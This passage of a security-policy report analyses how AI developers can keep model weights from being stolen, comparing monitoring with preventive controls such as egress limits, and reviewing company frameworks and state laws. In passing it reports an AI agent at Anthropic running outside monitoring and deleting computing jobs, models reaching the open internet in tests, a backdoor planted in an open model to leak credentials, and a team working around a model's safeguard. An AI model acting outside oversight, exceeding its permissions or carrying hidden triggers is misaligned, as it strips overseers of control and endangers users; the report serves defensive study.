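These caps are somewhat too strict, because an intruder rarely reaches the most valuable files on his first day. If a spy needed 60 of his 122 days to reach the weights, he would have 62 days for copying, and a cap of 1.5 megabits a second would be enough. But the caps are too loose for the half of intruders who stay longer than the median, so a developer that wants to stop most thefts has to plan for a much longer stay.

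Farhang and Grossklags examined public reports of breaches up to 2016 and found 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average. About 23% of the victims had discovered the intrusion within 20 days, 33% within 60 days and 72% within 198 days. With outbound traffic capped at 4.6 megabits a second, a terabyte takes 20 days to copy, so fewer than a quarter of these victims would have discovered the intrusion before losing a terabyte. Detection has probably improved since then, and AI companies should be better at it than the average victim.

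Farhang and Grossklags found only five cases that also had an exact time for when data was first taken. In four of them, data had clearly left before anyone discovered the intrusion. In one of those four, the thief first took data after two weeks and the victim noticed after a month. Five cases are far too few to estimate a rate. They also come from a database of breaches, which would tend to leave out attacks stopped before any data left.

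Victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, organizations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. Attackers usually reveal themselves to demand money. In ransomware cases, where attackers lock up a victim's data, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time.

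Organizations also tend to learn of an intrusion later when an outsider tells them. According to ZeroHunt, a security website that quotes a news summary of Mandiant's data, the median delay was about 9 days when organizations discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they heard from outside. A developer cannot count on being told about a theft of weights. A government that wants to keep its copy secret will not ask for a ransom, and outsiders may see nothing suspicious to report.

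### The thefts nobody has found

All these figures come from intrusions that someone discovered. A model theft that nobody noticed would not appear in them, so the recorded dwell times probably make detection look faster than it is.

Suppose intruders break into 100 companies, 60 of the companies discover the intrusion, and the median time to discovery among those 60 is 14 days. Only 30 of the 100 companies discovered the intrusion within 14 days, but someone who saw only the 60 recorded cases would think that half had. Nobody knows what share of intrusions goes undiscovered, and it is probably highest for the most skilled attackers.

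Mandiant's cases probably also include too few quick detections, because a company that blocks an intruder in the first hour may never call an investigator. This makes detection look slower than it is, but nobody knows how far that offsets the effect of thefts missing from the record. For weights, the missing thefts matter more than the missing quick detections, because each theft would be a permanent loss.

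A theft is especially likely to go undiscovered when it does no visible damage. ai.rud.is describes an AI agent at Anthropic that was running outside the company's monitoring and deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. If the agent had copied files instead, nothing would have been missing.

A fault in monitoring can also remove the evidence needed to discover it. For eleven months, a setting that switched off Anthropic's biology filters for its data-labeling suppliers also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. According to The Next Web, the company said this discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same reasoning applies to theft alarms, although Anthropic was writing about filters.

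A company that discovers an intruder may still be unable to tell what he took. Mandiant points out that many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, far less than the length of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. With 90 days of logs, a company that discovered an intruder on day 393 would have records only from day 303 onward. Copying a terabyte over a 1-megabit-per-second link takes about 93 days, so he could have finished months before those records begin. The company might then find no evidence of theft because the relevant logs had been deleted.

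A wider search helps if the records survive. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search that identified four tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. But people search for the kinds of incident they already know about. The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that the defenses work, and the IAEA warns nuclear operators not to take it as proof that they have deterred anyone.

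A developer can estimate how often its security team misses thefts by staging some of its own. It knows about every staged attempt, so it can count the ones the team misses. Mandiant recommends also using such exercises to measure how long security teams take to detect and respond. If the team stopped 20 staged thefts out of 20, the developer could be 95% confident that the chance of missing a theft of that kind was below about 14%. To be equally confident that the chance was below 1%, it would need about 300 successes in a row. The exercises cover only methods that the testers thought to try, and a state's intelligence agency may have others.

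## The arguments for and against relying on monitoring

The recorded lags count against monitoring as a protection for weights. How far a developer should still rely on it also depends on what prevention costs and whether prevention works. The case for relying on monitoring has four premises:

1. Capable attackers will get in, whatever barriers the developer builds.
2. Monitoring finds them once they are inside.
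3. A response then limits the harm.
4. Monitoring costs less research time than blocking.

The case for putting prevention first also has four:

1. The theft of weights is permanent.
2. Only an alarm before exit can stop it.
3. The attackers who matter most can be slower or quieter than the alarm.
4. Preventive controls can hold at a price the developer can bear.

### What people actually propose

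Almost no one proposes using only monitoring or only prevention. NVIDIA calls detection "similarly critical" and regrets that security engineers talk mostly about prevention, but its advice starts with safe file formats and "strong preventative controls". Thiergart and colleagues want the bandwidth limit on their weight enclave to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". They also want several layers of security around the building, partly to improve the chance of detecting intruders before they reach the protected area.

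Schwartau came closest to recommending monitoring alone, but he was writing in 1998 about business networks, where a fast response could still protect most of what mattered.

The practical disagreement is about what a developer should do once it has logins, logs and encryption in place. It can spend more on investigators, or it can accept isolation that slows its researchers down.

### What "assume breach" implies

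The US National Security Agency (NSA) backs the premise that capable attackers will get in. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* describes zero trust, an approach that assumes a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred" and does not trust a user or machine just because it is already inside the network.

NSA concludes from "assume breach" that systems should monitor constantly for malicious activity and keep verifying and limiting access to contain damage automatically. *Embracing ZT Security Model*, an earlier guide, pairs the same two measures and puts limiting access first. "Assume breach" therefore supports preventive controls inside the network as much as it supports monitoring.

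A developer can assume that an intruder has already got past one barrier without assuming that every barrier has failed. Suppose an intruder must pass three barriers to reach the weights and has an independent 50% chance at each. His chance of reaching them is 12.5%. If the developer assumes that he has already passed the outermost barrier, the chance rises to 25%, but the other two barriers are still worth having. If the developer assumed that all three had failed, it would have to assume that the intruder could also switch off the monitoring.

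### Whether monitoring finds capable intruders

An attacker skilled enough to get past the barriers may also be skilled enough to avoid the sensors, so the first two premises of the monitoring case are in tension. Its defenders can reply that an intruder needs only one flaw to get in but has to avoid notice at every step afterwards. If he needs ten steps to reach the weights and each has an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is:

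1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

This is a good argument when the attackers are outsiders who have to explore an unfamiliar network. An employee who works with the weights might need only two steps, which gives a 19% chance of detection. The number of steps also depends on how many internal barriers the developer has built, so the case for monitoring depends partly on preventive controls. Somebody also has to act on the alarm, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not do in June 2026.

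The case for prevention has a similar weakness. A thief can usually avoid an alarm by moving data slowly, but freely available models may catch up before he finishes. This objection holds only if the alarm or the cap on outgoing data forces him to move that slowly. If the link is fast and the alarm is poor, he can copy the data quickly without being detected.

### Learning from attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes the most rigorous argument for reacting to attacks. It models security as a repeated game. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, and the attacker, who can see the division, chooses a route. The defender then learns which route the attacker used and gradually moves money toward the routes that are attacked most.

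Over many rounds, this defender does almost as well as one who knew the whole system from the start and chose the best fixed defense. Barth and colleagues prove a limit on how much more an attacker can gain on average by facing the learner. For ten routes that are equally hard to defend, their formula gives:

| Number of attacks | Most the attacker can gain per attack, as a share of the defense budget |
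|---|---|
| 1 | 438% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% |

The first row provides no guarantee because, in this example, even the best defense cannot raise the attacker's costs by more than 100% of the budget.

Reacting to attacks can also work better than planning for them. If ten rooms look the same and only one holds anything the attacker wants, a defender who plans ahead without knowing which one has to spread the budget over all ten. A defender who reacts to attacks soon learns which room to protect. But an AI developer already knows that its weights are valuable, so it gains less from this kind of learning.

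The result from Barth and colleagues assumes that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget without penalty. Neither assumption holds for model weights, because the first successful theft may cause the entire loss, and a developer can't quickly shift money from investigators' salaries to tamper-resistant chips that take years to design. Barth and colleagues say that reactive methods are poorly suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round". Their method fits the outer layers of security better, since a developer that sees a hundred attempts a month to steal employees' passwords can learn from each one, including those that fail.

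### Whether any defense can withstand a state

If preventive controls can't stop the attackers who matter most, they look like a poor investment. Two participants in an online forum argued about this, and one defined state-proof security as an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. That is a yearly risk of theft of about 5% to 11%.

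The other, who had worked in formal security, thought nobody could protect a file in regular use that well. He also expected companies to refuse the necessary isolation. In his experience, organizations asked for high assurance, rejected the only measures that would provide it, and then treated a weaker substitute as equivalent. He would rather prepare for the harm after a theft, although he doubted companies would do this either, since they would have to admit that their defenses would probably fail.

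The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. The skeptic first took "top priority" to mean a priority of the whole Chinese state, while the other participant meant one of its three most important cyberattacks in a year. The skeptic still disagreed after this was clear. Neither offered evidence for a particular success rate, and the experts RAND consulted were also divided.

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report on weights, agrees with the skeptic about the present. He writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He thinks a US government program could change this. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not do the initial training. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that proved dangerous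 only after training. Full-scale secure data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, government teams would test important AI systems by attacking them, including by deceiving staff, physically breaking in and exploiting software flaws unknown to the software's makers.

This is a proposal, so it can't show that the resulting facility would withstand an attack. But the skeptic's pessimism does little to support monitoring. A state that can defeat the best barriers can probably avoid or disable the best alarms, and an alarm raised after the theft does not recover the stolen copy. His view better supports limiting the harm a stolen model can do, for example by fixing software flaws in advance, or not building the model.

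Barriers that fail against a state's top-priority operation can still stop everyone else. They also force the state to use one of the few such operations it can run. A state that could otherwise steal the weights of five companies with ordinary operations might have to choose among them if barriers made each theft require a top-priority operation.

### Attacks that AI carries out

AI shortens the time defenders have to respond because it can explore a network and write attacks faster than people can. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools sooner than defenders, who usually need to test them, get approval and install them on critical systems. He bases this on how organizations work and gives no measurements.

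When Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer the intruders' code because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A frontier model developer can avoid this delay by giving its security team a version of its model without those restrictions.

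AI cannot push data through a cable faster than the cable allows. Suppose a human team needs 60 days to get from its first break-in to the weights, and AI agents need one day:

| Cap on outgoing data | Human team, from entry to exit | AI agents, from entry to exit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 60 days | 1 day |
| 10 megabits a second | 69 days | 10 days |

Faster attackers leave defenders almost no time to respond on the fast link, but on the slow link defenders still have the 9 days it takes to transfer a terabyte. AI attackers therefore make a physical cap on transfer speed more valuable. They raise the value of software barriers less, because agents can search those barriers for flaws, as they did with OpenAI's package service.

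Defenders can also automate the response and cut a connection as soon as an alarm sounds. This answers the objection about speed but makes false alarms more disruptive. Ten false alarms a day that each cut the connection for ten minutes would take a service offline for 100 minutes a day.

### Deterrence

The prospect of being discovered, even late, could deter some thieves, which is probably the best answer to the claim that only an alarm before the weights leave can help. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of a 100-unit loss, late detection saved 0.5 units a year. If it also deterred three in ten thieves, the expected loss would fall from 10 units to 7, and late detection would save 5% of the remaining 7. The total saving would be 3.35 units, compared with 5 for a control that halves the chance of theft.

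Nobody seems to have measured what share of would-be AI thieves the risk of discovery deters. Prosecution is the clearest threat to employees. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. If the allegation is true, Linwei Ding's conviction nine months earlier did not deter him. But one failure of deterrence is weak evidence of how many other people decided against stealing, and Ding's eventual sentence of just under a year was a fairly mild warning.

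Governments more often respond to foreign organizations by publicly naming them. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models. The agencies say the extraction has gone on since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

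The advisory concerns distillation, in which every request passes through systems that the US companies or their resellers control. Investigators could name the companies doing the distilling even though they spread their requests over many accounts and proxies. Stolen weights running on a thief's own chips leave no such record. The distilling companies were also named nearly two years after the activity began, so naming them could deter only later campaigns.

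Monitoring can deter attackers, but it works best on people who have a career to lose and live where prosecutors can reach them. For a state, the possible penalty is diplomatic, and officials may judge that a frontier model is worth it. The deterrent is therefore weakest against the attackers whom the upper security levels are meant to stop.

### Rules before a harm and liability after it

Economists who study accidents have analyzed a similar choice between government safety rules, which apply before anyone is hurt, and liability, which makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. Like monitoring, liability depends on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong.

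Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he puts most of this into equations. The best level of precaution for society minimizes:

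*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Here *x* is spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm. Under liability, a company instead minimizes:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

The new terms are *q*, the chance that someone sues after a harm, and *y*, the company's assets. If *q* is below 100% or *y* is smaller than *h*, the company spends too little on precautions.

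Suppose a control costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft of weights from 10% to 5%, and that a theft would do $10 billion of harm to other people. The control saves society 5% × $10 billion = $500 million a year, so it is well worth buying. But suppose the company could pay at most $4 billion, and there is only a 20% chance that anyone traces the harm to the theft and sues. The company saves:

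5% × 20% × $4 billion = $40 million a year

The company would not buy the control unless a rule required it. If the company could pay the full $10 billion, the control would save it $100 million, and it would buy the control without a rule. It might also buy the control to protect its own business, since avoiding a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in sales is worth another $50 million. The case for a rule is therefore strongest when most of the harm falls on others and nobody can trace it, which could easily be true of a secret theft of weights.

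Rules also have a weakness in Shavell's model, because the regulator cannot see how much risk each company poses and so sets one standard for all of them. Low-risk companies then spend too much on precautions, and high-risk companies spend too little. Using both rules and liability is usually best, because liability leads the riskier companies to do more than the rule requires, and the rule can be less strict. Liability adds nothing only when the threat of paying damages is too weak to make any company exceed the standard.

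The best argument for the after-the-fact approach is its lower cost. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a regulator has to check companies whether or not harm occurs, while a court examines a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. For model weights, this saving is partly illusory because a theft that nobody notices never reaches a court.

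*Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* (Romanosky, 2019) applies the same analysis to data breaches. Romanosky agrees that rules suit catastrophic harms and harms that are hard to trace. But he objects that a regulator has to know which precautions work, and the security field has not established this. He also argues that companies should accept some breaches, because at some point further precautions cost more than they save.

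Accepting some breaches is reasonable for customer records, where most victims suffer no clear loss. It is harder to defend for model weights, where the theft of a single file could do far more harm. Evidence is also lacking for weights, since nobody has published a measurement of how much each RAND control lowers the chance of theft. An egress limit is a partial exception because anyone can calculate the minimum time it adds to a transfer, though its effect on the overall chance of theft is unknown.

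### Lost research time and competition

Monitoring probably takes less time away from research than strict isolation, which stops some work altogether, as OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 showed. But monitoring uses computing power, and staff may have to pause work when they cannot dismiss an alarm.

Some US officials consider even short delays dangerous. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which quotes him, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind.

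The same concern is also a reason to prevent theft. Suppose preventive controls slow research by 5%, which costs 18 days a year, and a theft would wipe out a lead of 198 days, or six and a half months. The controls protect the lead on average if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than:

18 ÷ 198 = 9 percentage points

If the chance of theft is 40% a year and the controls halve it, they save 40 days of lead and cause 18 days of delay. If the chance is only 10%, halving it saves 10 days, which is less than the delay. Sacks's argument is reasonable when theft is unlikely, but it weakens as models become more attractive to steal. The calculation covers only the lead, not what a thief might do with the model.

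A company that pays for security when its rivals do not may fall behind them. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom, and adds that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Developers' spending is therefore poor evidence of how much prevention is worth to everyone else.

Nevo, and Thiergart and colleagues, both propose building the slow parts now and postponing the daily restrictions. The SL5 Task Force wants a developer to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Waiting preserves most of the research speed until the danger is greater, but the developer could then spend up to six months without full SL5 protection after deciding it is needed. If the chance of theft is 20% a year at that point, it is about 11% over six months. The developer also has to recognize the right moment to start, under the same competitive pressure that made it wait.

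### One budget, three assets

One mix of controls does not suit every asset. Thiergart and colleagues would choose even a building's construction rules according to whether the developer mainly fears theft of weights and keys, or also fears sabotage and theft of research.

Suppose a developer protects its weights, its research insights and the integrity of its training. Without further security, each has a 10% chance a year of a breach that costs 100 units, so the expected loss is 10 units each. The developer can afford three equally expensive purchases for each asset, and each purchase adds either prevention or monitoring. One purchase of monitoring discovers 50% of breaches, two discover 70%, and three discover 80%. The other assumptions differ by asset:

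| | Weights | Research insights | Training integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a breach after one, two or three preventive purchases | 4%, 2%, 1.5% | 8%, 7%, 6.5% | 6%, 5%, 4.5% |
| Share of the loss that a discovery averts | 5% without an egress limit, 60% with one | 10% | 90% |

Prevention works best for the weights because the developer can limit access to them to a few narrow channels. In the model by Barth and colleagues, the cost that a defender imposes on an attacker is the defender's budget divided by the attack surface, a measure of how much there is to defend. Ten units of budget impose a cost of 5 on someone attacking an enclave with a surface of 2, but only 0.5 if the surface is 20, as it might be for research ideas that pass through many people and meeting rooms. An egress limit also wouldn't stop someone from recording those meetings with a device hidden behind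 a television.

The first preventive control to fund for protecting the weights is an egress limit, which slows outbound data so that many alarms have time to go off before the weights have left. For protecting the integrity of training, the first is signing checkpoints. Screening training data comes next, but it is less effective.

The expected loss is the chance of a breach × 100 × the share of the loss that remains. With two preventive purchases and one of monitoring, for example, the loss for the weights is 2% × 100 × (1 − 50% × 60%) = 1.4 units. All the combinations are:

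| Purchases for each asset | Weights | Research insights | Training integrity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of prevention | 1.5 | **6.5** | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Two of prevention, one of monitoring | **1.4** | 6.7 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| One of prevention, two of monitoring | 2.3 | 7.4 | **2.2** | 12.0 |
| Three of monitoring | 9.6 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 21.6 |

The best mix for each asset is in bold. Together these mixes leave a loss of 10.1 units, only slightly less than making two preventive purchases and one monitoring purchase for every asset. Buying only monitoring leads to a much larger loss, mostly because the weights then have no egress limit and nearly every alarm comes too late.

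The result for training integrity is the least certain, because it assumes that monitoring detects tampering as easily as theft. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. The backdoor's trigger caused the model to disclose a project's credentials. The researchers thought that almost none of the tools companies now run would detect such a backdoor.

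Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to verify a model's signature before testing its behavior, since "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". If monitoring found only a third as many breaches of training integrity as the example assumes, the best mix for protecting training integrity would change to two preventive purchases and one monitoring purchase.

The example also gives every asset the same value. If a theft of weights caused a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the developer should move one purchase from research insights to the weights, because it would lose 0.5 units on the insights and save 3.5 on the weights.

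## What developers' policies and the law require

The strongest written requirements to prevent the theft of model weights are in AI companies' own policies, which the companies can change. State laws in California and New York mostly require large developers to publish how they manage risks and to report serious incidents.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and lists weight security as a common element. It describes weight security as measures "to prevent model weight access by unauthorized actors". This aim is preventive, but it means little until a company specifies which unauthorized actors it intends to stop.

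### Which attackers Anthropic means to stop

Two companies' commitments bear most on the incidents of 2026, and Anthropic's are the more specific. Its ASL-3 standard covers state-sponsored hackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that single out Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks that exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls when it activated the standard in May 2025. Most of those it described are preventive, though it also uses central logs, automated alerts and decoys to detect attacks. Then, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

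Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of ASL-3 because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. ASL-3 mainly addresses models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and a major state already has experts who can do that. But a state that steals the weights may lose them or pass them on, possibly to the groups ASL-3 is meant to stop.

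Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it came into use. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone working secretly for a state. It argued that the danger came from many people using the model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk.

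The number of people who could steal the weights is a poor measure of this risk, because any one of them could publish the weights, as someone did with LLaMA's, and give everyone a model without reliable safeguards. The developer can't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

### From required safeguards to public goals

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic (2024) expected to need security against "model-weight theft by state-level adversaries" once its models could greatly speed up AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since 8 July separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

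Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect some models against states. For models that could replace top research teams or the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It says it cannot commit to following these industry recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for automated research includes ambitious security projects and close monitoring but sets no fixed security level.

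Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. This argument applies better to pausing development than to guarding weights. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief can target the least protected one, so a single company reaching SL4 would add little protection. If one company has a clear lead, its security matters a great deal whatever the others do. Anthropic partly accepts this, because it still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, a significant lead and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has that lead.

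The recommendations are stricter than ASL-3 about insiders. At the automated-research threshold, a developer should show that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not do much more catastrophic harm with the company's models than without them. Anthropic now thinks the industry should guard against a wider range of people, although its own binding commitments are weaker than before.

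Anthropic sets dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments". In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and AI systems searching them for theft and sabotage, by 1 January 2027. Its main preventive goal, due six months later, is to have made a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if the models arrive that early and both of these goals are met only on their due dates, the monitoring would be ready before the models, while much of the hardening would be finished after them.

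Anthropic has strengthened its roadmap in some respects. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It put less effort into matching physical security, and added separate goals for data center security. It also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights. It still says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

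### OpenAI's framework and Astra

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice, includes both preventive and detective controls. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, detailed logs and continuous monitoring. OpenAI also screens its staff and runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default". The framework has a separate entry for insiders but not for any class of outside attacker, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI means to stop criminals, intelligence agencies or both.

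OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a model that reaches the High capability level. At the Critical level, it requires them during development as well. Protection during development matters for weights because a thief can take a model months before its release.

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that it did not discuss which attackers OpenAI planned to withstand or provide for reporting security incidents. It also noted that High capabilities trigger security controls, but that the responses to Critical ones were "not yet specified". In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI said that security for high-risk models should be tailored "to prevent model exfiltration".

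OpenAI rates a model Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule this out for Astra, it announced isolated test environments, tighter network access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

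The framework led OpenAI to stop work that fell short of the new controls, which is more than a monitoring rule would have achieved. But OpenAI announced those controls only after the model existed, so a thief who took Astra in July would have faced the older ones. OpenAI also did not specify in its August announcement what kind of attacker the stronger weight protection should defeat. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

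### What the laws add

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to have a safety and security framework. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. It includes encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored access by staff, and protection against "threat actors", but its summary sets no minimum security level. METR's earlier sample, based on the code's third draft, called for "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The change suggests that the final code dropped SL3 as a fixed minimum, though METR warns that its sample may not match the code fully. A developer that follows the code still has to protect its weights but has more freedom to decide how well.

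California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes how it protects model weights in its framework, and OpenAI does so in its governance framework. Publication lets outsiders compare companies, though a general list of controls gives little evidence of how well those controls work.

The reporting duty is narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the exfiltration of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. If a developer discovers in June that a foreign agency has copied its model, and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft alone is not a reportable incident under this definition.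 If the stolen model helps injure someone in December, the theft becomes reportable then, six months after a warning would have been most useful.

New York first took a broader approach. According to National Law Review, the RAISE Act as the governor signed it in December 2025 made theft of weights and unauthorized access to them reportable if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, which would have covered a theft before anyone was hurt. But the amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced the whole article, so the older list is no longer law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also omits the annual third-party audits required by the version first signed.

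The amendment brought New York closer to California in other ways, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states now define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The start dates and reporting times come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

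| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or less if death or injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Before the amendment, New York's maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million in contracts if it reports a theft, and thinks a concealed theft has a 20% chance of becoming public. A $1 million penalty would add only $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment, and a $30 million penalty would add only $6 million. Customers' anger at a cover-up may deter a large company more than either penalty.

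The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which was published in June and makes recommendations for lawmakers, would define any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injured anyone. This would close the main gap in California's rule, though developers could still report only the thefts they discover.

### What an auditor can test

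Some controls are much easier to verify than others. An auditor with access to the systems could test the main ones as follows:

| Control | Possible test | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Try to send data faster than the cap allows | Whether the data could leave by a route outside the cap |
| Two-party authorization | Request access without a second approver, and check past approvals | Whether approvers understand what they approve |
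| Encryption | Check where the keys are and which programs can use them | Whether someone has already copied a key |
| Staff vetting | Check that the interviews and renewals took place | Whether a vetted employee is loyal |
| Monitoring | Stage a theft | How the team would respond to a method nobody tried |

The egress limit is probably the best candidate for outside verification. An auditor who knows the limit and the size of the model can calculate the minimum time needed to steal the weights, and could publish that time without revealing either number. The auditor would still have to search for routes that the limit doesn't cover.

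Anthropic's 2024 standard called for independent checks of its assumptions about attackers, tests by well-known outside hackers, and an audit of a sample of its controls in operation. Sampling is good at finding common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If 5% of past grants of access to the weights lacked a second approval, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% lacked it, the chance would fall to about 6%, even though a thief needs only one such grant. Sampling grants would also miss an engineer who reached the weights without going through the approval system, because no grant would be on record.

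Both companies also cite SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These can show that a company does much of what it claims, but they do not rate how well it would withstand a particular class of attacker. Anthropic had both by May 2025, but in 2026 it failed to notice for months that a partner's test environment was open to the internet. The audits may not have covered that environment.

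Anthropic's current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy also provides for outside experts to review the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. This review is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions are significant, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one. The experts see almost everything that the public version leaves out, and they can publish their disagreements.

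The reviewers must also be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy does not require experience in breaking into networks. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument about security makes sense, but they might not be able to tell whether its controls work. A security review team would need permission to attack the systems, as well as access to documents. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including what access they need.

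### What a report can achieve after exit

A shorter reporting deadline makes little difference if discovery is slow. If a company takes 122 days to discover an intrusion, Mandiant's median for espionage, it would have to report by day 137 under a 15-day deadline and by day 125 under a 72-hour deadline.

A report can still help others close the route the intruder used, but only if the details reach the software makers and developers who can act on them. Telling an official only that a theft has occurred is not enough. The report also has to come before the thief uses the model, and California's injury condition makes that unlikely.

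Confidentiality also limits what customers can learn about incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that incident reports in New York are exempt from the state's public records law, which makes it safer for a developer to describe a weakness it has not yet fixed. The state office that receives a report can share it, taking trade secrets and security into account, so a warning could reach other companies privately. The public will get only anonymized, combined summaries once a year, starting in 2028. These may eventually show how often such incidents happen, but not which company lost its weights.
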